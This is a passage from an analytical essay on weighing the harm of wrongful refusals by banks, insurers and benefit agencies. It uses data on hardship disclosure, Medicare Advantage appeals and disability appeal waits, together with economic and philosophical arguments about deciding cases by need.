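where $14.70 is the $15 of harm that appeals could prevent, minus 30 cents for the reviews. If everyone appeals, the cost is $7.15. If 42% appeal, it is $15.68, and if 11.5% appeal, it is $20.16, which is hardly better than having no appeals. Appeals do better than the imperfect hardship signal, at $13.35, only if more than about 58% of these customers use them.

The 42% and 11.5% are real figures from other settings. The first is the share of vulnerable UK customers who have told a financial firm about their circumstances, and the second is the share of denied treatment requests that patients or doctors appealed in one large US insurance programme. Neither is quite the figure used in the formula, which is the share of people with the most to lose who disclose hardship or appeal.

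### Telling a bank about hardship

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority expects firms to take particular care with vulnerable customers, meaning people whose circumstances make them especially susceptible to harm. These circumstances include poor health, a recent event such as a bereavement or redundancy, little ability to absorb a financial shock, and weak financial or digital skills.

The FCA commissioned a survey of 1,500 adults and longer interviews with 20 people for a review it published in March 2025. The results are in its *Vulnerability review* (2024). Most people answered online in March and April 2024, but interviewers visited some in person to include those who aren't online. About 1,000 of the respondents counted as vulnerable, so the category is much broader than people facing an emergency.

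According to the FCA's *Vulnerable customers encouraged to open up to firms* (2025), 42% of these vulnerable customers had told a financial firm about their circumstances. That includes 19% who said the firm had encouraged them to and 22% who felt it was necessary.

A quarter of vulnerable customers said they were uncomfortable explaining their situation to a firm. Of those, 37% were embarrassed, 24% didn't want the firm to treat them differently, 23% feared a worse deal, 19% didn't know the firm could help, and 16% worried about security.

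Since 58% of vulnerable customers had told no firm and only 25% felt uncomfortable, at least 33% had stayed silent for some other reason. The interviews suggest that many see no connection between their circumstances and their bank. One woman, whom the researchers call Louise, hadn't mentioned her heart condition because "it's got nothing to do with them". That is usually true. Someone with diabetes, for example, has no reason to tell a bank until it declines a payment for insulin. Others may stay silent because they underestimate the danger, like the patients who expected no harm from a month without their drugs.

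The fear of a worse deal has some basis. Another interviewee, Lorraine, lost her job while she and her husband were remortgaging, and the lender turned them down because of it, although she believed his income alone was enough. In the survey, 25% of vulnerable customers said a firm had refused them a product they considered suitable, compared with 11% of other customers. Disclosure may not have caused these refusals, since a lender can see a poor credit record without being told. But a customer can't easily tell whether a bank will use news of a redundancy to relax a fraud check or to cut their overdraft. A bank could make disclosure safer by promising to use what it hears only in the customer's favour.

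Most vulnerable customers who told a firm about their circumstances were glad they had. Among them, 74% said the firm asked the right questions, 57% felt it cared, and 58% said it made changes. Together, the figures imply that only about one in four vulnerable customers had both told a firm and seen it make changes.

The results of disclosure varied widely among the interviewees. Malik told his bank about his anxiety after a rent increase, and the same member of staff now rings him every three weeks. Marcus told his lender that he had lost his job, but felt the lender pressed him to keep paying as if nothing had happened. Bridget, who is blind, has to explain this again and again to firms that ask her to read out reference numbers.

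The 58% may also be higher than customers who stayed silent could expect. The interviewees tended to speak up when they could see how it would help, so the people who disclosed were probably those firms could help most easily. People with mental health conditions were among the least likely to disclose.

The regulator concluded that its guidance was still appropriate and added no new requirements, but it published examples of good practice. In the survey, fewer than half of those who disclosed said that a firm had encouraged them to. This suggests that more firms could inexpensively improve disclosure by asking, ideally when a decision is about to go against someone.

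### Appeals against US health insurers

Medicare Advantage consists of private plans that older and disabled Americans can choose instead of the government's own Medicare cover. The plans require prior authorization for many expensive services, meaning the insurer must approve the treatment before it will pay. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the US health policy research organisation KFF, analyses the figures that insurers must report to the government.

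In 2024, insurers refused 4.1 million requests in full or in part, or 7.7% of the total. A partial refusal might approve ten of 14 therapy sessions. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers reversed 80.7% of those they reconsidered, at least in part. Roughly 470,000 refusals were therefore appealed, 380,000 of them successfully, and about 3.6 million were not.

Not all of these decisions are automated. Insurers use AI to review some requests, but their reports don't separate those requests from the ones staff handled. A bill in Congress would require Medicare Advantage plans to tell the US health department how many requests they approved or denied with the help of such technology, and the department would publish the figures.

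Newer data cover two more markets: Medicaid managed care, in which private plans insure people on low incomes, and the Marketplace, where people buy their own insurance under the Affordable Care Act. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives these averages for non-urgent requests to the largest insurers in 2025:

| Market | Requests denied | Appealed denials that insurers reversed |
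|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care | 14% | 47% |
| Marketplace | 18% | 43% |

The earlier figure covered all Medicare Advantage insurers and included urgent requests, so the 67% doesn't mean that appeals have become less successful since 2024. The differences between markets may partly reflect what happens after a failed appeal. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own refusal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and expecting that review may make insurers more careful when they reconsider. The other two markets have no automatic medical review of this kind.

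### The denials that nobody appealed

We can't apply the 80.7% success rate to the 3.6 million refusals that nobody appealed and conclude that insurers wrongly refused 2.9 million more requests, because people choose which refusals to appeal. A doctor who has a clear scan and knows the insurer's rules is more likely to object than one who suspects the request was weak. Some patients may also have accepted a cheaper treatment that worked just as well.

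The success rate depends heavily on which cases people appeal. In June 2024, patients and providers appealed 18% of refusals to pay for a stay in a skilled nursing facility, and insurers reversed 95% of those, according to PALTmed (2026), an association for clinicians in long-term care. For the same insurers, ADvancing States' *Office of Evaluation and Inspections Data Briefs* gives reversal rates of 43% for rehabilitation hospitals and 36% for long-term care hospitals. A year with more appeals about nursing facilities would therefore have a higher overall success rate, even if insurers made no more mistakes.

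A random sample of refusals avoids this problem because it includes refusals whether or not anyone appealed them. HHS OIG, the inspector general of the US health department, had experts review 250 randomly chosen refusals that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers issued in one week of June 2019. They estimated that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules.

The table shows how many of the 3.6 million unappealed refusals were wrong under different assumptions.

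| Assumption | Share wrong | Number wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 13% of all refusals were wrong, including every one that an appeal reversed | 4% | 150,000 |
| Unappealed refusals were wrong as often as refusals in the 2019 sample | 13% | 470,000 |
| Unappealed refusals were wrong half as often as appealed ones | 40% | 1.5 million |
| Unappealed refusals were wrong as often as appealed ones | 81% | 2.9 million |

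The two lower figures seem more plausible because they are based on a sample that includes unappealed cases. But the sample is old and may miss some patients who were entitled to treatment. For example, if a doctor forgets to attach a test result, the insurer may be right to refuse on the evidence it has, but an appeal that includes the result will still succeed. The inspector general could resolve much of this uncertainty by reviewing a new random sample of unappealed refusals and asking the doctors for anything missing.

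### Whether serious cases are more likely to reach an appeal

The Commonwealth Fund's *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans* gives some indication of whether the patients who appealed had the most to lose, which even a perfect count of wrong refusals wouldn't show. The survey covered 4,589 working-age adults with private insurance in 2025. One in five said an insurer had refused to cover care that a doctor recommended for them or a family member in the past year.

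About half of those people had challenged the refusal, compared with 11.5% in Medicare Advantage. The two groups have different insurance, and some respondents may have counted a phone call as a challenge. People may also remember the refusals that frightened them and forget, or never hear about, those that their doctor's office sorted out. If memory explains much of the difference, that would suggest people contest serious refusals more often than trivial ones.

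Among those whose insurer refused to authorise care in advance, 41% said the refusal delayed treatment and 28% said a health problem got worse. Many who didn't appeal thought it would make no difference, doubted they had the right, or didn't know whom to contact. Only the first reason relates to the strength of a case, and it may be too pessimistic, because 30% of those who challenged an advance refusal got the care they had asked for and a quarter got approval for something else.

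People with less money seem to appeal less. Medical Economics (2025) reports on a study by Michal Horný and Alex Hoagland of 51,299 claims that private insurers denied between 2017 and 2019. Patients on low incomes were the most likely to have a claim denied and the least likely to have anyone contest it. When they or their doctors contested a denial, they also won less often, according to UMass Amherst, where Horný works. The claims were for preventive care and services that patients can plan ahead, so the patients mostly stood to lose money rather than urgent treatment, but the same bill hurts a poorer household more.

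### Deaths and bankruptcies during disability appeals

Some people with much to lose do appeal and then wait for years. *Social Security Disability* (2020), by the US Government Accountability Office, reports that 109,725 people died while waiting for a final decision on an appeal for disability benefits in fiscal years 2008 to 2019, or 1.2% of those who appealed. About 48,000 filed for bankruptcy while waiting in fiscal years 2014 to 2019, or 1.3% of those who appealed in that period. Examiners and judges make these decisions, so the figures are evidence about waiting rather than about software.

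Waiting may not have caused the deaths. People who apply for disability benefits are often seriously ill, and the agency has no data on the causes of death. Those who won benefits without having to appeal died at a higher rate than those still waiting. In 2017, about 0.9% of people waiting for a hearing before a judge died, compared with 3.6% of people whose benefits had begun within the previous two years. The agency approves the most severe conditions, such as terminal cancer, soonest.

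The share of appellants who died before a decision rose as waits got longer, but the extra waiting time alone could account for nearly all of the increase. Among people who claimed in fiscal year 2011 and appealed, the median wait was 572 days and 1.04% died before a decision. Among those who claimed in 2015, the median wait was 839 days and 1.57% died. If the risk of death per day had stayed the same, the longer wait would have raised the share from 1.04% to about 1.53%.

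The bankruptcies are just as hard to interpret. In the same six years, about 45,000 applicants went bankrupt before they claimed benefits and 90,000 after their final decision. Illness and lost wages could have caused many of these bankruptcies however long the wait was. About half of those who went bankrupt while waiting eventually lost their appeal, so a faster decision wouldn't have brought them any benefits.

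Researchers could measure the effect of delay by comparing similar people whose cases happened to go to faster or slower staff, much as the eviction study compared strict and lenient judges.

Even if delay never causes a death, it harms people who are owed money and die before it can help them. Applicants won 49% of the appeals that ended in this period. If those who died were entitled to benefits at the same rate, about 54,000 people died before receiving money they were owed. Their families could sometimes collect the back payments.

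People also drop out at each stage of appeal. Of those who lost the first review, 77% asked for a hearing before a judge. Of those who lost at the hearing, 35% went on to the agency's Appeals Council, and only 3.1% of those who lost every appeal within the agency went to court. The people who stopped may have had weaker cases, or they may have been too exhausted to continue.

### Burdens as a way of sorting people

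A burdensome process could be useful if it is mainly people with weak cases who drop out. Nichols and Zeckhauser made the classic argument for this in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* (1982). An agency often can't observe who needs help most, but it can make help tiresome to get. Nichols and Zeckhauser called such burdens "ordeals", and their examples included tedious paperwork and demeaning tests.

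Suppose a payment would give one person 100 units of well-being and another only 10. If claiming it takes effort equivalent to 11 units for each of them, only the first person will claim it. That effort is wasted, and it reduces the first person's gain from 100 units to 89. But the agency no longer pays the second person, so it can give more to people in need.

The argument depends on who finds the process hardest. Nichols and Zeckhauser say that a restriction must burden impostors substantially more than the people it is meant to help. If illness makes filling in the forms a burden of 120 units for the person who would gain 100, neither person claims.

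Whether someone appeals also depends on how likely they think they are to win. They will appeal if

*q* × *b* > *k*,

where *q* is the chance of success as they see it, *b* is what success is worth to them and *k* is the cost of appealing. Suppose an appeal to the bank takes a phone call that costs $10 in time and trouble, and both buyers think they have an 80% chance. The insulin buyer, with $500 at stake, expects to gain $400 and calls. The headphones buyer, with $5 at stake, expects to gain $4 and doesn't. The call has sorted them by need. But if the insulin buyer thinks the chance is only 1%, the expected gain falls to $5 and they don't call either.

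Three field studies show how this works with real applicants. All three cover applying for benefits rather than appealing, but the two decisions have the same structure.

The results most favourable to burdens come from *Self-Targeting* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2016), which reports an experiment run with the Indonesian government in 400 villages. The government was expanding a cash programme for very poor families, worth about $130 a year for six years. In half of the villages, chosen at random, officials listed potentially poor households, visited them and enrolled those who passed a test based on their possessions. In the other half, people had to travel up to a few kilometres to a registration site and queue to take the same test, and could lose half a day's work doing so.

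The families who received the money after applying were poorer, consuming 21% less than recipients in the other villages. The very poorest households were also twice as likely to get it. The burden worked mainly because richer people expected to fail the test, so even a small burden kept them away. The researchers also estimate that recipients would have been less poor on average if officials had tested every household at home. Among people who could pass the test, those who chose to apply were poorer in ways the test didn't measure.

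Making the trip longer reduced applications from rich and poor alike, without sorting them any better. Only about 60% of the very poor applied, even though the process was simple and the money was worth far more than the trip.

**US disability offices.** In the United States, a different kind of burden had the opposite effect. Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, studied what happened when the Social Security Administration closed 118 local offices. Staff there helped people apply for disability benefits but didn't decide whether anyone was disabled. The researchers compared areas that had just lost their nearest office with areas that would lose theirs several years later.

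The closures reduced applications by 10%, but they reduced the number of people who received benefits by 16%. In each postcode area, they reduced applications by about 3.3 and awards by about 2.6 per quarter. If the closures didn't affect the chances of those who still applied, about eight in ten of the people deterred would have qualified, compared with about half of applicants before the closures. The effect was largest for people with little education and low earnings.

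Deshpande and Li attribute only 4% of the fall in applications to longer drives and 54% to busier neighbouring offices, with the rest due to other burdens of switching offices. They show in an appendix that Nichols and Zeckhauser's model gives the opposite result if the burden takes mental effort instead of time. A well-paid worker loses more from an hour in a queue, but someone who left school early may lose more from a complicated form.

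The closures did sort people by need to some extent, deterring those with moderately severe conditions more than those with the most severe ones. Whether such a burden does more good than harm depends partly on whom the programme is meant to help. Under the government's standard for disability, the closures cost society 5.4 times what they saved. If only the most severely disabled should receive benefits, however, the closures did more good than harm.

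In *Take-Up and Targeting*, Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019) tested the effect of making food benefits easier to claim in Pennsylvania. Their sample was about 30,000 people aged 60 or over who were probably eligible for the benefits but didn't receive them. They divided these people at random into three equal groups. One group got letters saying that they probably qualified, another got the letters and an offer of help by phone with the application, and the third got nothing.

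After nine months, 6% of those who got nothing had enrolled, compared with 11% of those who got letters and 18% of those who were also offered help. The people who enrolled because of the letters or help were less needy than those who enrolled without prompting. They had higher incomes and fewer illnesses, and were more likely to speak English as their main language. This suggests that the old burdens had been sorting people by need, as Nichols and Zeckhauser predicted.

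But about 70% of the people who received letters never called, and they looked needier than those who did. The burden of applying had deterred some of the better-off, but many of the worst-off stayed away for another reason, perhaps because they hadn't opened the letter or thought applying was pointless. The researchers found signs that needier people underestimated their gains from applying by more than others did.

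Together, these studies suggest that a burden sorts people by need when it is small compared with what the needy stand to gain, requires only what everyone can do, such as making a short trip, and is followed by a check reliable enough that people with weak cases have good reason to expect to fail. People must also know that help exists and have a fair idea of their chances. A burden sorts people by capacity when it demands literacy, persistence, good health or knowledge of the rules, because hardship often leaves people with less of these. A one-minute call to lift a fraud block could therefore be a useful screen, but a ten-page form for someone who has just lost their income probably isn't.

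### Appeals written by AI

A chatbot can turn a refusal letter and a few notes into a formal appeal within minutes, so the person no longer has to write well or know which rule to cite. This lowers *k* in the formula by removing much of the burden that screens out people less able to appeal.

Suppose that writing an appeal costs someone $100 in time and effort, and a chatbot reduces this to $5. A patient with $500 at stake and a 10% chance of winning expects to gain $50, so they would appeal only with the chatbot's help. The same is true of a patient with $20 at stake and a 40% chance, who expects to gain $8. Reviewers would hear from more people in serious trouble, but also from many more with little to lose.

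If an institution received many more appeals but had the same number of reviewers, everyone would wait longer. Longer waits could discourage people from appealing. When disability offices closed, crowding at the remaining offices deterred far more applicants than distance did. The institution would therefore need a quick way to find urgent appeals, for example by asking each person when the refusal will start to hurt them and checking the cases with the earliest dates first.

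If letters become easier to write, accounts of hardship could also become less informative. A reviewer may now take a detailed, well-argued letter as a sign that the writer cares a great deal about the result. Once anyone can produce such a letter, the reviewer has to look for evidence that is harder to fake, such as a prescription or an eviction notice. Asking for these documents brings back some of the work that easier writing removed, for people who may have trouble finding them.

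A chatbot also helps only those who use it. In Pennsylvania, most people didn't call even after a letter told them they probably qualified and offered free help. Someone who doesn't know they can appeal, or who is too ill to try, won't ask a chatbot to write an appeal.

To reach people who don't appeal, an institution could start the review itself, as Medicare Advantage does when an insurer upholds its own refusal. Suppose it cost $50 to review each of the 3.6 million refusals that nobody appealed, or about $180 million. If 81% of them were wrong, each correction would cost about $62. If 13% were wrong, it would cost about $385, and if only about 4% were, about $1,190. Even the highest figure could be worth paying to correct a wrongly refused stay in a nursing facility, but probably not a few wrongly refused sessions of extra therapy.

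## Whether it is fair and workable to decide like cases differently by need

Even if a bank could find out, at no cost, exactly how much each wrongful block would hurt the affected customer, its customers could still disagree about whether it should use this information.

### Two payments of $1,200

Two customers with similar account histories each try to pay $1,200, one for rent and the other for a holiday. The fraud model gives both payments a 20% chance of being fraudulent. Suppose a wrongful block would do $600 of harm to the tenant and $50 of harm to the holidaymaker, who can book again tomorrow. With a $4 handling fee, a formula that includes this harm sets the blocking threshold at about 34% for the rent and 4% for the holiday, so the bank approves the rent and blocks the holiday.

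The holidaymaker can reasonably complain that the two customers get different answers when the evidence of fraud is equally strong in both cases. Equal treatment is also easy to audit, and it stops staff from bending the rule to favour people they find sympathetic.

The reply is that the same decision can give unequal weight to people's interests. Blocking either payment prevents the same theft, but blocking the rent risks twelve times as much harm to an honest customer. A bank equally concerned for both customers would count a dollar of harm to either the same, and so would take that difference into account.

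The economist Amartya Sen similarly argued that people in different circumstances need different amounts of goods to meet the same needs, so judging only by the goods leads to a "partially blind morality". *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice* (Cohen, 1989) quotes this phrase and gives the example of someone who needs twice the normal share because half of what they receive pays for kidney dialysis.

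The table shows the average cost of each policy for the two payments, counting theft, fees and harm to honest customers.

| Policy | Rent | Holiday | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve both | $240 | $240 | $240 |
| Block both | $484 | $44 | $264 |
| Approve the rent, block the holiday | $240 | $44 | $142 |

The better of the two policies that treat the customers alike costs $98 more per payment than deciding by need. Some people would accept the extra cost to have a rule that is easy to check.

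The case for equal treatment is strongest when an institution is deciding what someone did. Hardship isn't evidence of innocence, and an agency shouldn't find someone guilty of fraud on weaker evidence because that person can afford the fine. But a block is a precaution against a possible loss, so it makes sense to consider how much harm the block itself would do.

Deciding by need can also be unfair if the bank judges need by category. The holiday might be a last visit to a dying parent, and the tenant might have plenty of money in another account. "Rent" and "holiday" are proxies for need, as the amount is, though probably better ones.

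### Whether strength of desire makes a need urgent

The holidaymaker might insist that losing the trip would feel worse than paying the rent late. If harm depends on how strongly people want something, the bank would have to take that claim seriously.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon (1975), in *Preference and urgency*, argued against judging the urgency of claims by a subjective standard, which relies only on the preferences of the people affected. He called all other standards objective. He thought subjective standards give answers about urgency that strongly contradict our intuitions. His best-known example is a man who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. Scanlon allows that the man may have some claim to help with the monument, but not as strong a claim as he would have to help with getting enough to eat.

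On this view, urgency depends on what the interest is, judged by a standard that people can share. An institution could apply such a standard fairly easily. For example, a bank could publish a short list of urgent purposes, such as medicine, food, housing and heating, and callers would not gain priority by sounding more desperate. But a list would leave out unusual emergencies, such as needing a plane ticket to reach a child in hospital abroad.

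Scanlon admitted that the reasons for preferring objective standards seemed inconclusive and possibly circular. For example, we might call food urgent because people ought to help the hungry, and then say people ought to help because food is urgent.

Two decades later, Scanlon (1996) returned to the problem in *The Status of Well-Being*. He argues that the measures we use to compare people's well-being already contain moral ideas about what we owe each other. He didn't consider this fatally circular, because an argument for a principle can rely on other moral ideas as long as it doesn't assume the principle itself.

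The lecture also suggests a limit to what a bank owes its customers. Parents have reason to want their children's lives to go as well as possible, but Scanlon thinks our duties to people in general are only to avoid harming them and to relieve their pain and distress when we can without great sacrifice. A bank could accept a duty not to leave a customer without insulin, but no responsibility for whether they enjoy their summer.

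Cohen saw nothing very odd in a believer asking for public help with an expensive form of worship, since everyone should be equally able to worship. He made an exception for a religion that demands a monument precisely because monuments are expensive, since the believer wouldn't want anyone to relieve them of the expense.

Cohen and Scanlon also disagreed about whether it matters how an interest arose. Cohen thought justice should make up for bad luck but not for the results of genuine choices, while Scanlon thought the origin of an interest doesn't affect the strength of someone's claim to help with it. They were discussing expensive tastes, but the same question arises with emergencies. Suppose one customer has run out of insulin because the pharmacy lost an order, and another because they ignored three reminders. By Cohen's reasoning, the first has a stronger claim in justice, though he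 would allow charity toward the second. A fraud filter should ignore the difference, because the bank has no good way to find out who is to blame and both customers would become equally ill.

Welfare theorists measure every loss by its effect on a person's well-being, which some understand as pleasant experience and others as getting what one wants. They usually agree with Scanlon about insulin and food, because illness and hunger greatly reduce well-being on either understanding. They can also count the plane ticket as urgent without needing a list.

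A measure based on feelings can fail people who have lowered their expectations. Cohen reports Sen's objection that someone who has learned to live cheerfully with adversity shouldn't lose their claim to help. A customer who often skips meals might tell the bank that a blocked grocery payment is nothing serious. A list of needs that included food would protect them anyway.

### Whether losses can be compared at all

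All these views assume that we can compare one person's loss with another's, which the economist Lionel Robbins questioned in the 1930s. According to *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, he believed that every mind is completely inscrutable to others. On this view, we can observe that the tenant would rather pay the rent than go on holiday, but not that the tenant's loss is greater than the holidaymaker's. The figures of $600 and $50 would then be value judgements, not measurements.

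Robbins's conclusion was milder than this suggests. According to Mises Wire, a website devoted to the free-market Austrian school of economics, he didn't dismiss such comparisons as meaningless. In a 1938 comment, reprinted as Robbins (1997), *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, he described the practical implications of his disagreement with fellow economist Roy Harrod as "very slender".

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, offered a way to make the comparison by imagining an equal chance of being in the place of anyone affected by a decision. In a passage quoted in *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism*, Harsanyi argues that a rational person in this position would choose whatever gives the highest average utility. Someone with an equal chance of being the tenant or the holidaymaker would therefore want the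 bank to approve the rent and block the holiday, since that policy does the least harm on average.

The exercise would require you to imagine the tenant's savings, landlord and worries, and you might get them wrong. Harsanyi accepts that whether the comparison has an objective basis depends on how many facts are available about the people involved.

The bank needs only a rough comparison. For a $1,200 payment with a 20% chance of being fraudulent, approving is better if a wrongful block would do more than $295 of harm, and blocking is better if it would do less. The bank only needs to know that the tenant's loss would probably be above $295, not that it would be exactly $600. The bank also can't avoid comparing losses, because giving every customer's loss the same value, or no value, is already a comparison and probably a bad one.

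A harder objection to Harsanyi is that averaging allows many small gains to outweigh one grave loss. If a stricter filter saved 400 customers $5 each and did $1,505 of harm to one insulin buyer, its total benefit would exceed its harm, but someone who gives priority to the worst-off would still reject it.

### Measuring fairness by what happens to people

Research on fair algorithms usually compares how often a system makes certain decisions or errors in different groups, for example whether creditworthy men and women are equally likely to get a loan. *First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues, 2026) instead defines fairness by the utilities of the people being judged. It gives each combination of decision and outcome one value for the institution and another for the person, then averages the personal values within each group.

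They consider two measures of fairness. The egalitarian measure is based on the gap between groups, and the Rawlsian one, named after the philosopher John Rawls, is based on how well the worst-off group does. Suppose one policy gives two groups average benefits of 10 and 6, and another gives both groups an average of 5. The second policy is fairer by the egalitarian measure, although it leaves both groups worse off on average, while the first is fairer by the Rawlsian measure.

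The choice can substantially reduce a lender's utility. On German loan data, a lender that used separate thresholds for each group could keep about 98% of its maximum utility while doing well on the Rawlsian measure, but closing the gap completely left it with less than 75%. Gupta and colleagues therefore recommend that institutions and the people affected look at the available trade-offs before choosing a policy.

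Their main proof concerns whether making some decisions at random can help. Suppose one lending policy earns 100 with a gap of 10 between groups, and another earns 60 with no gap. Choosing between them by coin toss for each applicant earns 80 on average, with a gap of at most 5. This improves on the best non-random policy that earns 80 if that policy has a gap of 8, but not if its gap is 4.

The general result is that randomising improves the available trade-offs only where ordinary policies leave this kind of room for improvement. It assumes that each party's utility is a weighted sum of how often each combination of decision and outcome occurs, and that, by the fairness measure used, a mix of two policies is never less fair than the average of the two.

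The researchers tested this on five datasets about lending, hiring and sepsis, two of them synthetic. They scored each type of policy by how much of the range between the worst and best trade-offs it covered. With the same rule for both groups and the egalitarian measure, randomising raised the score from 0.01 to 0.30 on one set of loan data but left it at 0.16 for sepsis. Randomising made little difference under the Rawlsian measure.

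Randomising also reopens the question of equal treatment. Two tenants with identical payments would have the same chance of approval, but one might be approved and the other refused. That would be hard to justify to the tenant who was refused, especially if someone could have found out with a phone call who needed the money.

The framework doesn't solve the problem of the insulin buyer either, because it assigns the same utility to everyone in a group who gets the same decision and outcome. If the groups are men and women, a woman buying insulin counts the same as a woman buying headphones. In one test, Gupta and colleagues assumed that women gain more than men from a loan they repay, and the general pattern held. A bank could define the groups by hardship instead, but it would need a signal of hardship. The researchers chose the utilities in their experiments as illustrations, and they acknowledge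 that real ones may be disputed or badly estimated.

### The same decision with different consequences

An institution can also change the consequences of a decision for people, such as the size of a fine or a benefit. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, call these consequences "stakes". An institution can set stakes in this sense, whereas what is at stake for the insulin buyer depends on that person's circumstances.

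In their model, people decide whether to comply with a rule, such as reporting their income honestly. Complying has a cost, *k*, which varies between people. The system can't observe compliance directly, but it gives a favourable decision to a share *T* of those who comply and a smaller share *F* of those who don't. If a favourable decision is worth *r*, a person complies when

*k* ≤ *r* × (*T* − *F*).

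For example, if *r* is $200, *T* is 95% and *F* is 45%, people comply if it costs them no more than $100.

The paper considers two common tests of fairness. One requires that people who behave the same way have the same chance of a favourable decision, whatever their group. The other requires that a favourable decision be equally reliable in each group. Earlier researchers proved that an imperfect system generally can't pass both tests if the groups comply at different rates. Suppose *T* is 90% and *F* is 10% for everyone. In a group where half the people comply, 90% of favourable decisions go to people who complied. In a group where 16% comply, the figure is only 63%.

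Penn and Patty prove that an institution can pass both tests by changing the consequences until the groups comply at the same rate. In one example, 50% of one group and 16% of the other would comply without any incentive. A large enough reward for the second group raises its rate to 50%, but people in the two groups then get different rewards for the same decision.

If complying is harder across the whole of one group, in a precise statistical sense, the institution can pass both tests only by offering the groups different rewards. Otherwise it can pass both with equal rewards, but sometimes only by discouraging everyone from complying. In another example, 50% of one group and 84% of the other would comply without any incentive, and equal rewards make the rates match only by lowering both to 16%.

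The model assumes that people know how the system works and can change their behaviour in response. It could fit tax reporting, but not a decision about whether someone has diabetes. It shows when equal treatment in one respect rules out equality in another, but it doesn't show that unequal consequences are fair. Many institutions already accept unequal consequences, for instance when they scale fines to income.

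The formula also implies that making it easier for people in hardship to succeed gives others less reason to be honest. Suppose an agency becomes more lenient towards people who report hardship, so that 99% of honest claims and 85% of dishonest ones succeed. The difference falls from 50 percentage points to 14, and people now comply only if it costs them no more than $28.

### How many false claims a system can absorb

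If saying "it's for insulin" makes a bank less likely to block a payment, thieves will learn to say it. The bank doesn't have to stop every false claim, though, because refusing all hardship claims also does harm.

In the $80 example, the imperfect hardship signal flagged a mix of customers with $500 and $5 to lose, and the average harm among the honest ones was about $152. Let *f* be the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent. Approving them all costs $80 × *f* per payment on average, while blocking them all costs $4 + $152 × (1 − *f*). The two are equal when

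*f* = 156/232, or about 67%.

| Share of flagged payments that are fraudulent | Average cost of approving | Average cost of blocking |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | $32 | $95 |
| 60% | $48 | $65 |
| 80% | $64 | $34 |

The example started with a 40% chance of fraud, so of 1,000 flagged payments, 400 would be fraudulent and 600 honest. The number of fraudulent payments could triple to about 1,200 before the bank would do better to block every flagged payment.

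Larger payments leave much less room for false claims. If the average harm stayed at $152 but the payment were $1,200, the break-even point would fall to about 12%. A bank could therefore accept unverified claims for small payments and require evidence for large ones. This is a good use of the payment amount because it limits how much a bank can lose to a false claim.

Honest customers can also weaken the signal by exaggerating. If twice as many of those with only $5 to lose claimed hardship, the average harm would fall to $91 and the break-even point to 56%. If every honest customer claimed hardship, the break-even point would be 31%, the same as without any signal.

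A bank that counted only its own costs would stop accepting hardship claims much sooner, at its usual 5% threshold for an $80 payment. Regulators who leave the decision to banks should expect them to reject these claims long before false claims outweigh the benefit to customers.

### What checks cost honest people

Verification can make leniency worthwhile even when most claims are false. Suppose that 70% of flagged payments are fraudulent, and that blocking them all costs about $50 per payment while approving them all costs $56. If a $10 check stops 80% of the fraudulent payments and wrongly rejects 10% of the honest ones, the average cost falls to about $28, provided the check is quick enough that the delay does no harm.

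If the check wrongly rejects half of the honest customers, the average cost rises to $47, and the bank gains very little from checking. This could happen if the bank demands a doctor's letter at ten o'clock at night, when a sick person may be unable to produce one but a professional thief may have a forgery ready. Paperwork can also screen out the people least able to complete it, as the evidence on disability offices suggested.

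Researchers have studied this problem in other settings. Penn and Patty describe work by Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan on cases where some groups find it harder than others to adjust to a system's rules. In such cases, a rule that ignores group membership can still disadvantage one group. Penn and Patty also cite research by Milli and colleagues showing that making a system harder to manipulate can burden some people more than others.

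Checking the payment may be easier than checking the customer's circumstances. A thief gains little by sending $1,200 to a landlord whom the customer has paid every month for two years, so the bank could approve that payment without asking about the customer's savings. A payment to a stand-alone pharmacy is less attractive to a thief than one to a shop that sells electronics. This wouldn't help the insulin buyer at the large retailer unless the retailer told the bank that the payment came from the pharmacy counter.

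The bank could also limit how often a customer can claim hardship without evidence. A limit of one claim a year would cap the loss from each stolen account, but a gang with a hundred accounts could still make a hundred claims. If the filter wrongly blocked three insulin purchases in a year by an honest customer with a long illness, and each block did $500 of harm, the customer could use their one claim for only one of the blocks and would still suffer $1,000 of harm from the other two.

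A fairer limit would let the customer claim again if the cardholder hadn't disputed the approved payment after, say, two months. The limit would then mainly affect accounts with a disputed or very recent claim.

Penalties for false claims are less promising. The threat of closing an account doesn't deter a thief who is using someone else's card, but it could frighten an honest customer who isn't sure whether their problem counts as hardship. The bank would also need to identify liars accurately, and Michigan's wrongful fraud accusations show how much damage mistakes can do.

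### Privacy and the later use of hardship data

To decide by need, an institution has to learn about people's needs. Cohen imagines an official from a "Ministry of Equality" at the door, asking, "Are you, by any chance, unusually happy today?" He thought that such surveillance could be a good reason not to pursue equal welfare fully, but that welfare could still be the right thing to care about. Similarly, privacy can be a reason for a bank to find out less about its customers, but it is no reason to think that harm to them doesn't matter.

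How much the bank intrudes depends on when it seeks information about need. Suppose it searches the messages of 10,000 customers for signs of hardship, and 100 of them later make a payment that it would otherwise block. In the $80 example, the imperfect signal saved $8.50 per doubtful payment, so the total saving would be $850, or 8.5 cents per customer searched. Many people would want more than that to accept the search. Asking only the 100 customers when the bank is about to block their payments would intrude on far fewer people and let them decide what to reveal, though some would say nothing.

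Once an institution has recorded a sensitive fact, people may find it hard to control where it goes. *What We Informationally Owe Each Other*, by Rubel, Castro and Pham, describes Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman whom the Red Cross turned down for a job after a background report confused her with a woman of the same name in Illinois who faced a drug charge. ChoicePoint, which produced the report, said it couldn't change the sources it used, so the charge could appear again the next time an employer asked for a report.

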